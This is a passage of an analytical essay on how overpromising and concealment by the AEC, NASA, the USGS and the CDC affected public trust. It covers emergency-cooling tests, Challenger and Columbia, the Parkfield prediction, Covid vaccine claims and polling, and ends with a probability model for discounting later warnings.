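The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a commercial plant, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict how full-size systems would perform. One of the scientists said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not put a number on the margin of safety. Around the same time, researchers at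 Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes around the fuel could turn brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers had claimed they would survive up to 2,700°F.

The AEC then tried to keep the results within the agency.

| 1971 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The Idaho contractor reports "little or no cooling" of the core |
| March | Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, says his staff are unsure they can testify that some plants' cooling systems are adequate; he tells a task force he had set up earlier in the year to study the problem as a priority, and wants no public discussion until it reports |
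| 13 April | Seaborg tells President Nixon at a cabinet meeting that the chance of an accident is "so small it's difficult to estimate" |
| Spring | Two members of the Joint Committee hear about the problem while visiting Idaho, and Seaborg hastily writes to the committee's chairman |
| 26 May | The *Washington Post* reports the tests on its front page |
| 4 June | Nixon calls the breeder the best hope for economical clean energy |
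| 19 June | The AEC issues interim rules on emergency cooling before its task force has finished |
| 22 June | The Joint Committee opens hearings on slow licensing |

The AEC was reviewing more than fifty plant applications, some regions were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was already complaining about delays. Opponents were citing emergency cooling in their objections to individual plants. Seaborg was also seeking Nixon's support for the breeder. Seaborg seems to have believed what he told the president, because Walker finds many signs that the technical results did not greatly trouble him.

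The head of the task force, Stephen Hanauer, was more worried. He learned that the Idaho researchers had dismantled the test equipment and had no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT there were due to lose their jobs. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked. For the first time, Seaborg telephoned the budget office to ask for more money for light-water safety, and he got $2 million. Another AEC official told the Joint Committee that the agency needed an extra $30 to $40 million.

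### The hearings and the end of the AEC

The interim rules required that the tubes around the fuel stay below 2,300°F in an accident, so a few plants would have to run 2% to 8% below full power. The AEC hoped the rules would end the argument. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called for a halt to new operating licences. Staff at Oak Ridge doubted that 2,300°F was low enough. In December a licensing board considering the Indian Point 2 plant in New York said it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

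The AEC then opened the rules to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways. The technical questions turned out to be ones that time and money could answer, so the AEC could probably have announced the bad result in February 1971 along with a plan to investigate it. Instead, the hearings led to months of front-page stories about the AEC's safety program.

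Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, attributes this to criticism that the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It had separate staffs for the two roles, but the same five commissioners controlled both. Citizens who opposed a licence felt that the result was settled before the hearing, because the regulatory staff had by then worked through the application with the utility, and the AEC rarely refused a licence. According to Walker, another motive was Nixon's wish, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, for an agency that could license plants faster. Congress therefore split the AEC with support from both advocates of stricter regulation and those who wanted faster licensing.

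### Forecast or concealment?

Strauss's forecast probably did the AEC little harm. In 1967, thirteen years after his speech, 62% of Americans said they would support a nuclear plant in their own area. In a similar survey published in early 1971, only 44% said they would, and 30% said they would object. Support fell so long after the speech that the forecast is unlikely to have caused the drop. The cooling affair cannot have caused it either, since the public did not hear about the tests until May 1971.

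Between the two surveys, people heard about hot water from power plants killing fish and about claims that permitted levels of radiation could cause thousands of cancers. They also saw the government lose credibility over the Vietnam War. A student in Vermont thought a scientist from an AEC laboratory sounded good but said, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

Walker nevertheless holds the AEC responsible for much of the damage, although he was the official historian of its successor and had no obvious reason to be harsh. He writes that it "sabotaged its own credibility" by putting the growth of the industry ahead of regulation. He cites its reluctance to control hot-water discharges, its narrow reading of a new environmental law, its refusal to let states set stricter radiation limits, and the rushed cooling rules. He does not include the price forecast. In the mid-1960s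 the AEC also updated an older study of how much harm a severe reactor accident could do. It decided not to publish the update, and later denied that it existed, because it feared the results would increase opposition.

He also notes that the AEC's regulators kept reactors out of big cities and demanded stronger pressure vessels over the industry's objections, but critics gave them little credit. Concealment does harm partly because it undermines this kind of credit. Once people learned that the AEC had hidden one bad result, they could not know whether its good results were the whole story.

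The conflict of duties and the concealment therefore did far more damage than the speech. Promises of cheap energy still contributed, because senior officials who believed in the breeder reactor had a reason to spend less on testing the reactors already on order.

### A flight a week

When NASA sought funding for the Shuttle in the early 1970s, it forecast a cost of about $10.5 million per flight, assuming about one flight a week. The program needed much the same engineers, launch pads and control rooms however often it flew, so the cost of each flight depended mainly on how many flights shared them. If these fixed costs were $2 billion a year, they would add $40 million to the cost of each flight at 50 flights a year and about $222 million at nine.

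The most Shuttle flights NASA ever made in a year was nine, in 1985, when it was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in 2011 that the program had cost about $1.5 billion per flight over its lifetime, in 2010 dollars. The original forecast was under $60 million per flight in the same dollars.

On 28 January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger, flying the program's 25th mission, broke apart shortly after launch and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a joint of one of its booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. It found that NASA had planned its flight rate without providing the staff, parts and equipment to achieve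 it.

The strain showed in training, spare parts, staffing and safety reviews. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. It had 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed. Technicians had taken parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready, which meant more handling and more chances of damage. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious error with liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch in January 1986. Managers held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit, so they could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors later found in that Shuttle's boosters.

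The investigators found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch that day. The pressure came from the schedule, which the White House and Congress had encouraged. Reagan had declared in 1982 that the program's first priority was making the Shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective."

NASA's use of the word "operational" for the Shuttle affected its safety reporting. In 1983 it stopped requiring its project offices to report all flight-safety problems to the Shuttle's program managers in Houston. The official who proposed the change later explained that the old requirement was not productive for the operational phase. In a chapter on what it called the silent safety program, the Rogers Commission described a rise in O-ring damage that those managers then missed. In the first nine flights, engineers had found one damaged O-ring in the type of joint that failed on Challenger.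 From the tenth flight to the 25th, more than half the missions had such damage. Nobody in the safety program had put together the figures that showed this increase.

The safety staff also worked for the people they were checking. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At NASA headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference on the evening before the launch, when engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly.

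### One in 100, or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The table shows what else the two estimates imply.

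| | Engineers: 1 in 100 | Managers: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between losses at 24 flights a year | About 4 years | About 4,200 years |
| Chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |
| Expected losses in the program's 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimate made a loss within the first 25 flights nearly 900 times more likely than the managers' estimate did. The engineers spoke to Feynman after the Challenger accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. But he also cited a launch-range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. The officer thought special care might get the risk somewhat below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

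Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed it, in which case they had hardly been talking to their engineers. In a passage quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he said he thought the worst consequence was that the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the seven people who died on Challenger.

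### From promise to safety judgment

The AEC and NASA programs went wrong in much the same way. Officials promised benefits that depended on building many reactors or flying many missions, and they then had to keep up the pace. After that, acknowledging a safety problem had consequences far beyond the repair itself. An engineer who wanted to redesign an O-ring joint in 1985 was also asking NASA to ground the fleet and give up its flight rate and cost forecast. For the AEC, taking the cooling tests seriously in public meant possible delays to dozens of plants.

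Safety statements made under this kind of pressure are weak evidence, even when the speaker is sincere. An assurance is informative only if the speaker would have said something different had the danger been greater. Seaborg told Nixon in April 1971 that an accident was extremely unlikely, two months after the contractor had reported that the emergency cooling failed in the tests. He would presumably have said the same if the tests had gone well, so Nixon could learn almost nothing about emergency cooling from his assurance.

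Pressure to promote a technology can lead an agency to give misleading assurances about safety even when nobody lies. AEC officials knew about the bad result and dishonestly kept it from outsiders, but at NASA much of the bad news never reached the top. In 1985 Jesse Moore, the official in charge of the Shuttle program, heard that raising the leak-test pressure would cure the O-ring erosion. The higher pressure had already been in use for some time and was probably making the damage worse. The Rogers Commission concluded that nobody had deliberately deceived Moore, though he was "obviously misled". Outsiders could not have told from either agency's assurances whether the speakers were hiding a problem or did not know about it.

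NASA met its public deadline for the Moon landing without undermining its safety program, and the Rogers Commission held up Apollo's extensive safety checks as a model. But Apollo had far more money for each flight than the Shuttle did, and NASA had strengthened those checks after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. A public deadline seems most dangerous when an agency has promised more than its budget can support, as NASA had with the Shuttle.

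### What separation changed

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources. The commission blamed the nation's reliance on the Shuttle for "relentless pressure" to fly more often, in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to its administrator, but the safety staff still depended for much of their funding on the programs they checked.

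In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had been working towards a fixed February 2004 deadline for a stage of the International Space Station, and had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote most of the accident report's chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger disasters. According to the summary of her work in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, decisions by politicians and by NASA's engineers and managers combined to produce both disasters, and schedule pressure persisted even after Columbia.

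Congress separated regulation from promotion more completely in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulators in January 1975 and had no duty to promote the industry. That year it published a large study of reactor accidents, begun under the AEC, whose summary concluded that the risks were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Outside experts and some of the NRC's own staff objected that the data did not support the summary. In January 1979 the NRC publicly withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. This was a real change from the AEC, which had denied that an unfavourable study existed.

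Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of a reactor's core melted. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced it. Regulators had concentrated for years on breaks in large pipes and paid much less attention to small failures that operators might make worse. During the accident, officials and company experts contradicted one another about the danger. One poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new plants than favoured it.

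Separating regulation from promotion therefore removed a reason to doubt the regulators' honesty, but it could not make them better at foreseeing accidents. It also did not win over every state government. In the 1980s New York refused to help plan evacuations around the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC was willing to license Shoreham for low-power running, but the plant never went into commercial service.

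The NRC is also less free of promotional duties than it once was. In 2024 Congress required it to say in its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

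## Earthquake prediction and Covid-19 vaccines: agencies that overpromised and later had to warn

The US Geological Survey (USGS) promised too much about earthquake prediction, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about Covid-19 vaccines. Each then had to persuade the same public that a danger was real, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA, after promising benefits, had told the public that the danger was low.

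### The hope of predicting earthquakes

In the early 1970s many seismologists thought they were close to predicting earthquakes. Soviet researchers had reported that seismic waves slowed down in the rock around a coming earthquake and returned to normal speed shortly before it struck. In 1973 Christopher Scholz and two colleagues at Columbia University proposed in *Science* that rock under great strain opens up tiny cracks, which slow the waves. Water then seeps into the cracks, they argued, which restores the waves' speed and makes the rock weak enough to slip. If they were right, seismologists could expect an earthquake when a slowdown ended, and a bigger one the longer it had lasted.

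In February 1975, Chinese officials ordered evacuations around the city of Haicheng hours before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. The next year, a National Research Council panel suggested routine prediction might be ten years away, and in 1977 Congress made prediction one of the aims of a national earthquake program.

The evidence had begun to weaken before that law passed. In July 1976 an earthquake that nobody had officially predicted killed about 240,000 people at Tangshan, by the Chinese government's count. The Haicheng earthquake had followed an unusual burst of small shocks, but most large earthquakes do not. American seismologists also timed waves from California quarry blasts, whose exact times and locations they knew, and found that the waves did not slow before earthquakes.

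### Parkfield

The USGS concentrated its prediction research on Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or every 22 years on average. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, forecast that the next one would strike before 1993. The USGS (1985) announced that state and federal panels had reviewed and accepted the forecast. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first prediction the federal panel had approved, and it came with 95% confidence. Four years earlier, the panel had rejected a government physicist's prediction of a giant earthquake off Peru, which never came.

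The 95% estimate depended heavily on how Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake. The gaps between the six Parkfield earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh considered the 1934 earthquake early and left it out of their timetable, and the other five then fell close to a straight line pointing to 1988. If Parkfield earthquakes instead came at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of one in any eight-year period would be about 30%, and about 18% of gaps would last 38 years or more.

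In October 1992, weeks before the forecast period ended, a magnitude 4.7 shock struck and California officials warned of a 37% chance that the expected earthquake would follow within three days. It did not occur. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) described the studies behind the 95% figure as apparently "over-simplified".

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost 12 years late. It had the expected size and broke the expected stretch of fault, but the rupture travelled in the opposite direction from the one in 1966. *Comparison with the forecast*, a page from California's joint earthquake-monitoring network (CISN), judges the forecast partly correct. Magnitude 5 foreshocks had preceded the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes by 17 minutes, but the 2004 earthquake had no such foreshock. Researchers had surrounded the fault with instruments for nearly 20 years,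 but Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, reported no obvious precursors. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable" and called for work on forecasting where and how hard the ground would shake.

In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, the seismologists David Jackson and Yan Kagan argued that the forecast had been too vague to count as a prediction, and that an earthquake roughly matching it could easily have happened by chance. The forecast relied on the idea that a stretch of fault repeatedly produces similar earthquakes. That idea had failed comprehensive tests, but official hazard calculations still used versions of it.

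A forecast made with 95% confidence should fail one time in 20, so the miss alone does not show that this one was overstated. Its weak point was that the forecasters had only six earthquakes and explained away the one, in 1934, that did not fit the pattern. But they published their data and method, and Bakun, who had made the forecast, was the lead author of the paper that reported its errors. Californians had reason to doubt the agency's competence at prediction, but much less reason to doubt its honesty than people living near reactors had to doubt the Atomic Energy Commission's.

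### Thirty-year odds

Starting in 1988, the USGS and its partners published 30-year earthquake probabilities. In 1990, a year after the Loma Prieta earthquake killed 63 people in and around the San Francisco Bay Area, a working group estimated a 67% chance of another earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the region by 2020. Later groups used a slightly lower threshold, magnitude 6.7, and estimated the chance at 62% in 2003 and 72% about a decade later.

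The period covered by the 1990 forecast ended without a magnitude 7 earthquake in the Bay Area, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The forecasters had given that outcome a one-in-three chance. A single outcome can rarely disprove odds like these, which protects the agency but also makes the forecast hard for the public to check.

There is a little evidence of how people responded to the new odds. In September 1990 the USGS sent out more than two million copies of a newspaper insert explaining them. The sociologists Dennis Mileti and JoAnne Darlington surveyed residents afterwards and found that many had read it, looked for more information and prepared their homes. The National Research Council panel's ten-year forecast of routine prediction had already failed by then, but that did not stop these people from acting on a warning. They had also just lived through the Loma Prieta earthquake,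 which probably persuaded them more than the insert did.

Later behaviour is harder to interpret. The share of insured Californian homes with earthquake cover fell from about a third in 1996 to about 12% ten years later, but insurers had raised prices and reduced coverage after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, so the fall may not reflect fading belief in the danger. The most useful comparison would be how much people near Parkfield believed the USGS before and after 1993, but nobody seems to have asked them.

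### What the vaccine trials measured

The first Covid-19 vaccine trials tested whether a vaccine kept people from falling ill. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers two doses of either their vaccine or a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed symptomatic Covid-19. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of these cases (1 minus 8/162). Moderna's trial of about 30,000 volunteers measured 94% efficacy, and all 30 severe cases were in the placebo group.

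The main results left out infections without symptoms, and neither company designed its trial to measure whether vaccinated people could infect others. The companies had also followed the volunteers for only about two months, so nobody could say how long the protection would last.

The vaccines saved a very large number of lives. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccination had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in its first year, or 19.8 million if unreported Covid deaths are included. In 2025, John Ioannidis, a critic of genomic medicine's promises, and his colleagues estimated that it had prevented about 2.5 million deaths by the end of 2024, plausibly between 1.4 and 4 million. The estimates differ largely because they use different assumptions about how deadly the virus was and how well the vaccines worked. Even if the true number was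 1.4 million, vaccination was one of the more successful medical programs in recent history.

### What officials said in 2021

On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The same day the CDC published a study of 3,950 health workers and other front-line staff who had tested themselves every week. Full vaccination had cut their infections, with or without symptoms, by 90%, which meant some vaccinated people still caught the virus. A CDC spokesperson qualified Walensky's statement within days.

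Other officials kept making the claim. In May Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, said that vaccinated people become a "dead end" for the virus. In July, when the more contagious Delta variant already caused most American cases, President Biden said on television that vaccinated people would not get Covid. Like the earlier claim, both statements were overclaims, because the vaccines' effect was strong but partial.

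A week after Biden spoke, the CDC again advised many vaccinated people to wear masks indoors. One reason was an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, after crowded summer events. Health officials counted 469 cases among state residents, 74% of whom were fully vaccinated. That figure alarmed people more than it should have, because most adults in the state were vaccinated, so most cases would be among vaccinated people even if the vaccine worked fairly well. Five people went to the hospital and nobody died. But tests suggested that vaccinated patients carried about as much virus as unvaccinated ones, which contradicted what officials had said in the spring.

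Protection also faded with time, and faster against Omicron, the variant that became dominant at the end of 2021. In England, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine cut illness from Omicron by 66% in the first weeks and by 9% after about six months. Protection against severe illness declined much less. In CDC data from the same winter, two doses prevented 57% of hospital admissions with Omicron after six months, and a booster raised that to 90%.

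Officials could not have foreseen Omicron in March 2021, so their forecast failed partly through bad luck. But the vaccines' protection also faded, and officials knew the trials had covered only two months and could easily have said so.

### Confidence in scientists since 2020

Since 2016 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the combined share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount," from the full results in Pew Research Center (2026). Officials made their vaccine claims between the November 2020 and December 2021 surveys.

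| Group | April 2020 | November 2020 | December 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 89% | 85% | 78% | 79% |
| Scientists | 87% | 84% | 78% | 77% |
| The military | 83% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| School principals | 83% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Police officers | 78% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 63% | 60% | 55% | 56% |
| Journalists | 48% | 46% | 40% | 47% |
| Business leaders | 48% | 46% | 40% | 36% |
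| Elected officials | 36% | 36% | 24% | 28% |

Public confidence in medical scientists fell seven points in 2021, the year of the vaccine claims, and confidence in scientists in general fell six. But confidence also fell in groups that had made no promises about vaccines. Religious leaders and police officers lost five points, elected officials lost twelve, and the military, which had just made a chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan, lost nine. The vaccine overclaim can therefore explain at most a small part of the fall in confidence in scientists.

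In 2016, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as the 77% in 2025. The share with a great deal of confidence rose from 21% to 28% over the same period. Confidence had risen unusually high by 2019 and 2020, and a good part of the later decline only undid that rise. But confidence in medical scientists is still five points below its 2016 level.

Confidence in scientists fell mostly among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports a 22-point drop among them between April 2020 and December 2021, with little change since. In October 2025, 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Black Americans' confidence was about the same as five years earlier. All these groups had heard the same claims about vaccines, but Democrats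 were more likely to have believed them and been vaccinated, so disappointment alone should have lowered their confidence more.

The parties had also begun to diverge before there was a vaccine. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* followed the same Americans from March to August 2020 and found Republicans and Democrats drifting apart in how threatening they thought the virus was and how they felt about a future vaccine. The researchers suspected that differing trends in trust in the media were responsible. Partisanship can lower trust in scientists without any failed forecast, as the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden found, although that effect was much smaller for scientists in general than for the journal. The vaccine overclaim may still have done its damage among people who already distrusted the speakers, by giving them a good example to cite, but polls with a few questions a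 year cannot detect that.

### Schools, mandates and the CDC

School closures are a likely reason why public confidence in principals fell 18 points between April 2020 and December 2021, twice the drop for scientists. Anger over the closures may also have reduced confidence in the scientists who advised on them, but Pew's question cannot show by how much.

Mandates are harder to separate from the overclaim, because the case for requiring a vaccine rests partly on its protecting other people. When officials said that vaccinated people did not spread the virus, they strengthened the argument for dismissing workers who refused the vaccine. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared American states that imposed mandates with states that banned them. The mandates did not raise Covid vaccination, and people in the states that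 had them were later less likely to take boosters and flu vaccines. This suggests that people resented being compelled, perhaps partly because the reason they were given turned out to be wrong.

Trust in the CDC fell further than trust in scientists, but much of the fall came too late for the 2021 claims to explain it. In polls by the health research group KFF, the share of adults who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Between those dates, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines, became health secretary and replaced all the agency's outside vaccine advisers. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, also dates a decline in confidence in US health institutions to the start of President Trump's second term. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg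 Public Policy Center, 69% of Americans still trusted scientists working on vaccines at least a moderate amount.

### Did people act on the later warnings?

The CDC's first big warning after the overclaim came in the summer of 2021, when Delta was filling hospitals, and many people responded. In a KFF survey of people who had decided to get vaccinated that summer, the major reasons included the rise in cases (39%), reports of crowded local hospitals (38%), and knowing someone who had died or fallen seriously ill (36%). These people acted even though they had just seen officials reverse their mask guidance. But they were responding mostly to dangers they could see around them, and they might have done the same without the CDC's warning.

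About 81% of Americans took at least one dose of the original vaccines, but only 17% took the updated booster that came out in September 2022, and about 23% of adults took the 2024–25 version. Roughly twice as many adults get a flu shot, which health officials never claimed stops infection. The broken promise may not be the reason for the low booster uptake. By 2022 most people had caught the virus at least once and survived, Omicron was milder for people with some immunity, and a booster offered a healthy young adult only a small benefit, so even someone who believed everything the CDC said that year could reasonably skip it.

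The best evidence of lasting damage to trust comes from people who gave reasons for their scepticism. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people in Germany who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that officials had left out key information, such as uncertainties and harms. The survey covered only hesitant people, who may have been looking for a respectable reason for their hesitancy, and most of them did not report this effect. Even so, their answers are unusually direct testimony that overconfident messages about one vaccine can make people less receptive to messages about others.

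Vaccination of American children changed less, and the cause is unclear. The share of kindergartners with both measles shots fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. The largest yearly drop, 1.3 points, came in 2020–21, when many schools were closed and many children had missed check-ups.

### Experiments on confident claims

Experiments can separate the effect of an overclaim from the politics around it, because researchers choose who hears which message. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports a series of experiments that Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, using messages about models of how the virus would spread. Confident, fatalistic messages persuaded people more than messages that admitted uncertainty, but reading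 that scientists had reversed a projection was associated with lower trust in science. Support for using the models fell by 13% among people who read a sceptical quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, while criticism from Republicans had little effect.

Kreps and Kriner tested forecasts of deaths, which are closer to warnings than to benefit forecasts. Their participants also read about a reversal without having heard the original projection from the same scientists, so the study could not show whether hedging that projection from the start would have reduced the loss of trust.

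For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government official announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, would significantly reduce infections and would let the government lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, why the official could not be more precise, and that the official hoped restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

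After the announcement, the group that had heard the hedged version trusted the official as much as the group that had heard the confident one. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the confident version. The difference was 0.34 of a standard deviation, which means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had heard the confident version would trust the official less about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had made no difference. Willingness to take the vaccine also dropped more in that group, although the final gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

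The true figure of 40% was also below the range in the hedged announcement, so the official in that version was wrong too. Admitting uncertainty seems to have helped even though the official understated it. The sample was mostly young, female and distrustful of the government, the vaccine was imaginary, and the official's promise failed within minutes of being made.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, ran a larger and more tightly controlled version with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Everyone saw the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, and some also saw the range around it. At first, seeing the range did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. Everyone then learned that the real figure was at the bad end of the range. When the estimate was about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were now significantly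 more willing to take the vaccine than those who had not. The difference for safety was in the same direction but could have been due to chance, perhaps because people still saw a rise in serious side effects from 2 to 6 in 10,000 as tiny. Ranges did little to protect people's opinion of how good the vaccine was, and the researchers did not measure trust in whoever had made the estimate.

Results from other fields do not all agree. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors thought less of forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty and then been wrong, but did not move their money. That resembles Congress's treatment of fusion in the 1970s. They also cite an experiment on geological forecasts, which is the closest to the Parkfield case. Once an unlikely event had happened, certain and uncertain forecasts did not differ in how much they damaged credibility.

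Admitting a drawback has an immediate disadvantage that giving a range may not have. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read plain statements of a hypothetical vaccine's weaknesses, such as being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable". The plain negative statements made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. The vague version did not increase willingness either, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more believable. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe the same results and say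 the candid version was barely worse for willingness than the vague one. An agency that expects to speak to the public again would do better to be candid.

None of these studies examined whether people who had seen an official's promise fail would then disbelieve that official's warning about a different danger, which is the question the USGS and CDC cases raise.

An agency can lose trust by expressing doubt that the evidence does not justify. In 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had reflected the scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism, to stress uncertainty instead. Researchers then showed different versions of the page to nearly 3,000 Americans, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that the uncertain wording made vaccines seem riskier,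 reduced people's intention to vaccinate and lowered their trust in the CDC.

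## How much a broken benefit forecast should weaken a later warning

When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned Americans about the Delta variant in the summer of 2021, its director's claim that vaccinated people do not carry the virus had just proved wrong. Polls show roughly how people responded, but not how much a sensible listener should have discounted the warning. Simple probability helps estimate that discount, which depends heavily on what kind of speaker the listener thinks would have made the earlier claim.

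### Reliable speakers, promoters and exaggerators

Suppose people are unsure which of three kinds of speaker an institution is. A *reliable* speaker tries to describe benefits and dangers accurately and usually succeeds. A *promoter* overstates benefits and hides dangers. An *exaggerator* overstates both, perhaps because dramatic statements attract money and attention.

A broken benefit forecast makes it more likely that the speaker is a promoter, who oversells benefits, or an exaggerator, who overstates benefits and dangers alike. A later warning is more credible if it comes from a promoter and less credible if it comes from an exaggerator. If an estate agent who has oversold several houses tells a buyer that the next one has damp in the walls, the buyer should probably believe it, because such agents seldom volunteer bad news. If a newspaper that has announced several miracle cures now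 announces a deadly plague, its readers learn very little, because it would probably have reported one even without good evidence.

The *likelihood ratio* of a warning is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A warning with a ratio of 9 is strong evidence, but one with a ratio of 1 is no evidence, because the speaker is equally likely to give it whether or not the danger is real.

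### A worked example with invented numbers

Let *r* be the chance that the speaker is reliable, so that 1 − *r* is the chance that the speaker is of the other kind. Write *b* for the chance that a speaker's benefit forecast turns out broken, *h* for the chance that the speaker warns when there is a danger, and *f* for the chance that the speaker warns when there is none. The subscript 1 marks the reliable speaker and 2 the other kind. After a broken forecast, the chance that the speaker is reliable becomes

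*r*′ = *r*·*b*₁ / (*r*·*b*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*b*₂)

The likelihood ratio of a warning from a speaker of uncertain kind is

*L* = (*r*·*h*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*h*₂) / (*r*·*f*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*f*₂)

with *r*′ in place of *r* once the forecast has failed. The odds of danger after the warning are the odds before it multiplied by *L*.

The numbers that follow are invented. The audience starts out 60% sure that the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker's forecast has a 20% chance of being broken, and an unreliable speaker's has an 80% chance. A reliable speaker has a 90% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. A promoter's chances are 30% and 1%, and an exaggerator's are 95% and 90%. Before anyone speaks, the danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9.

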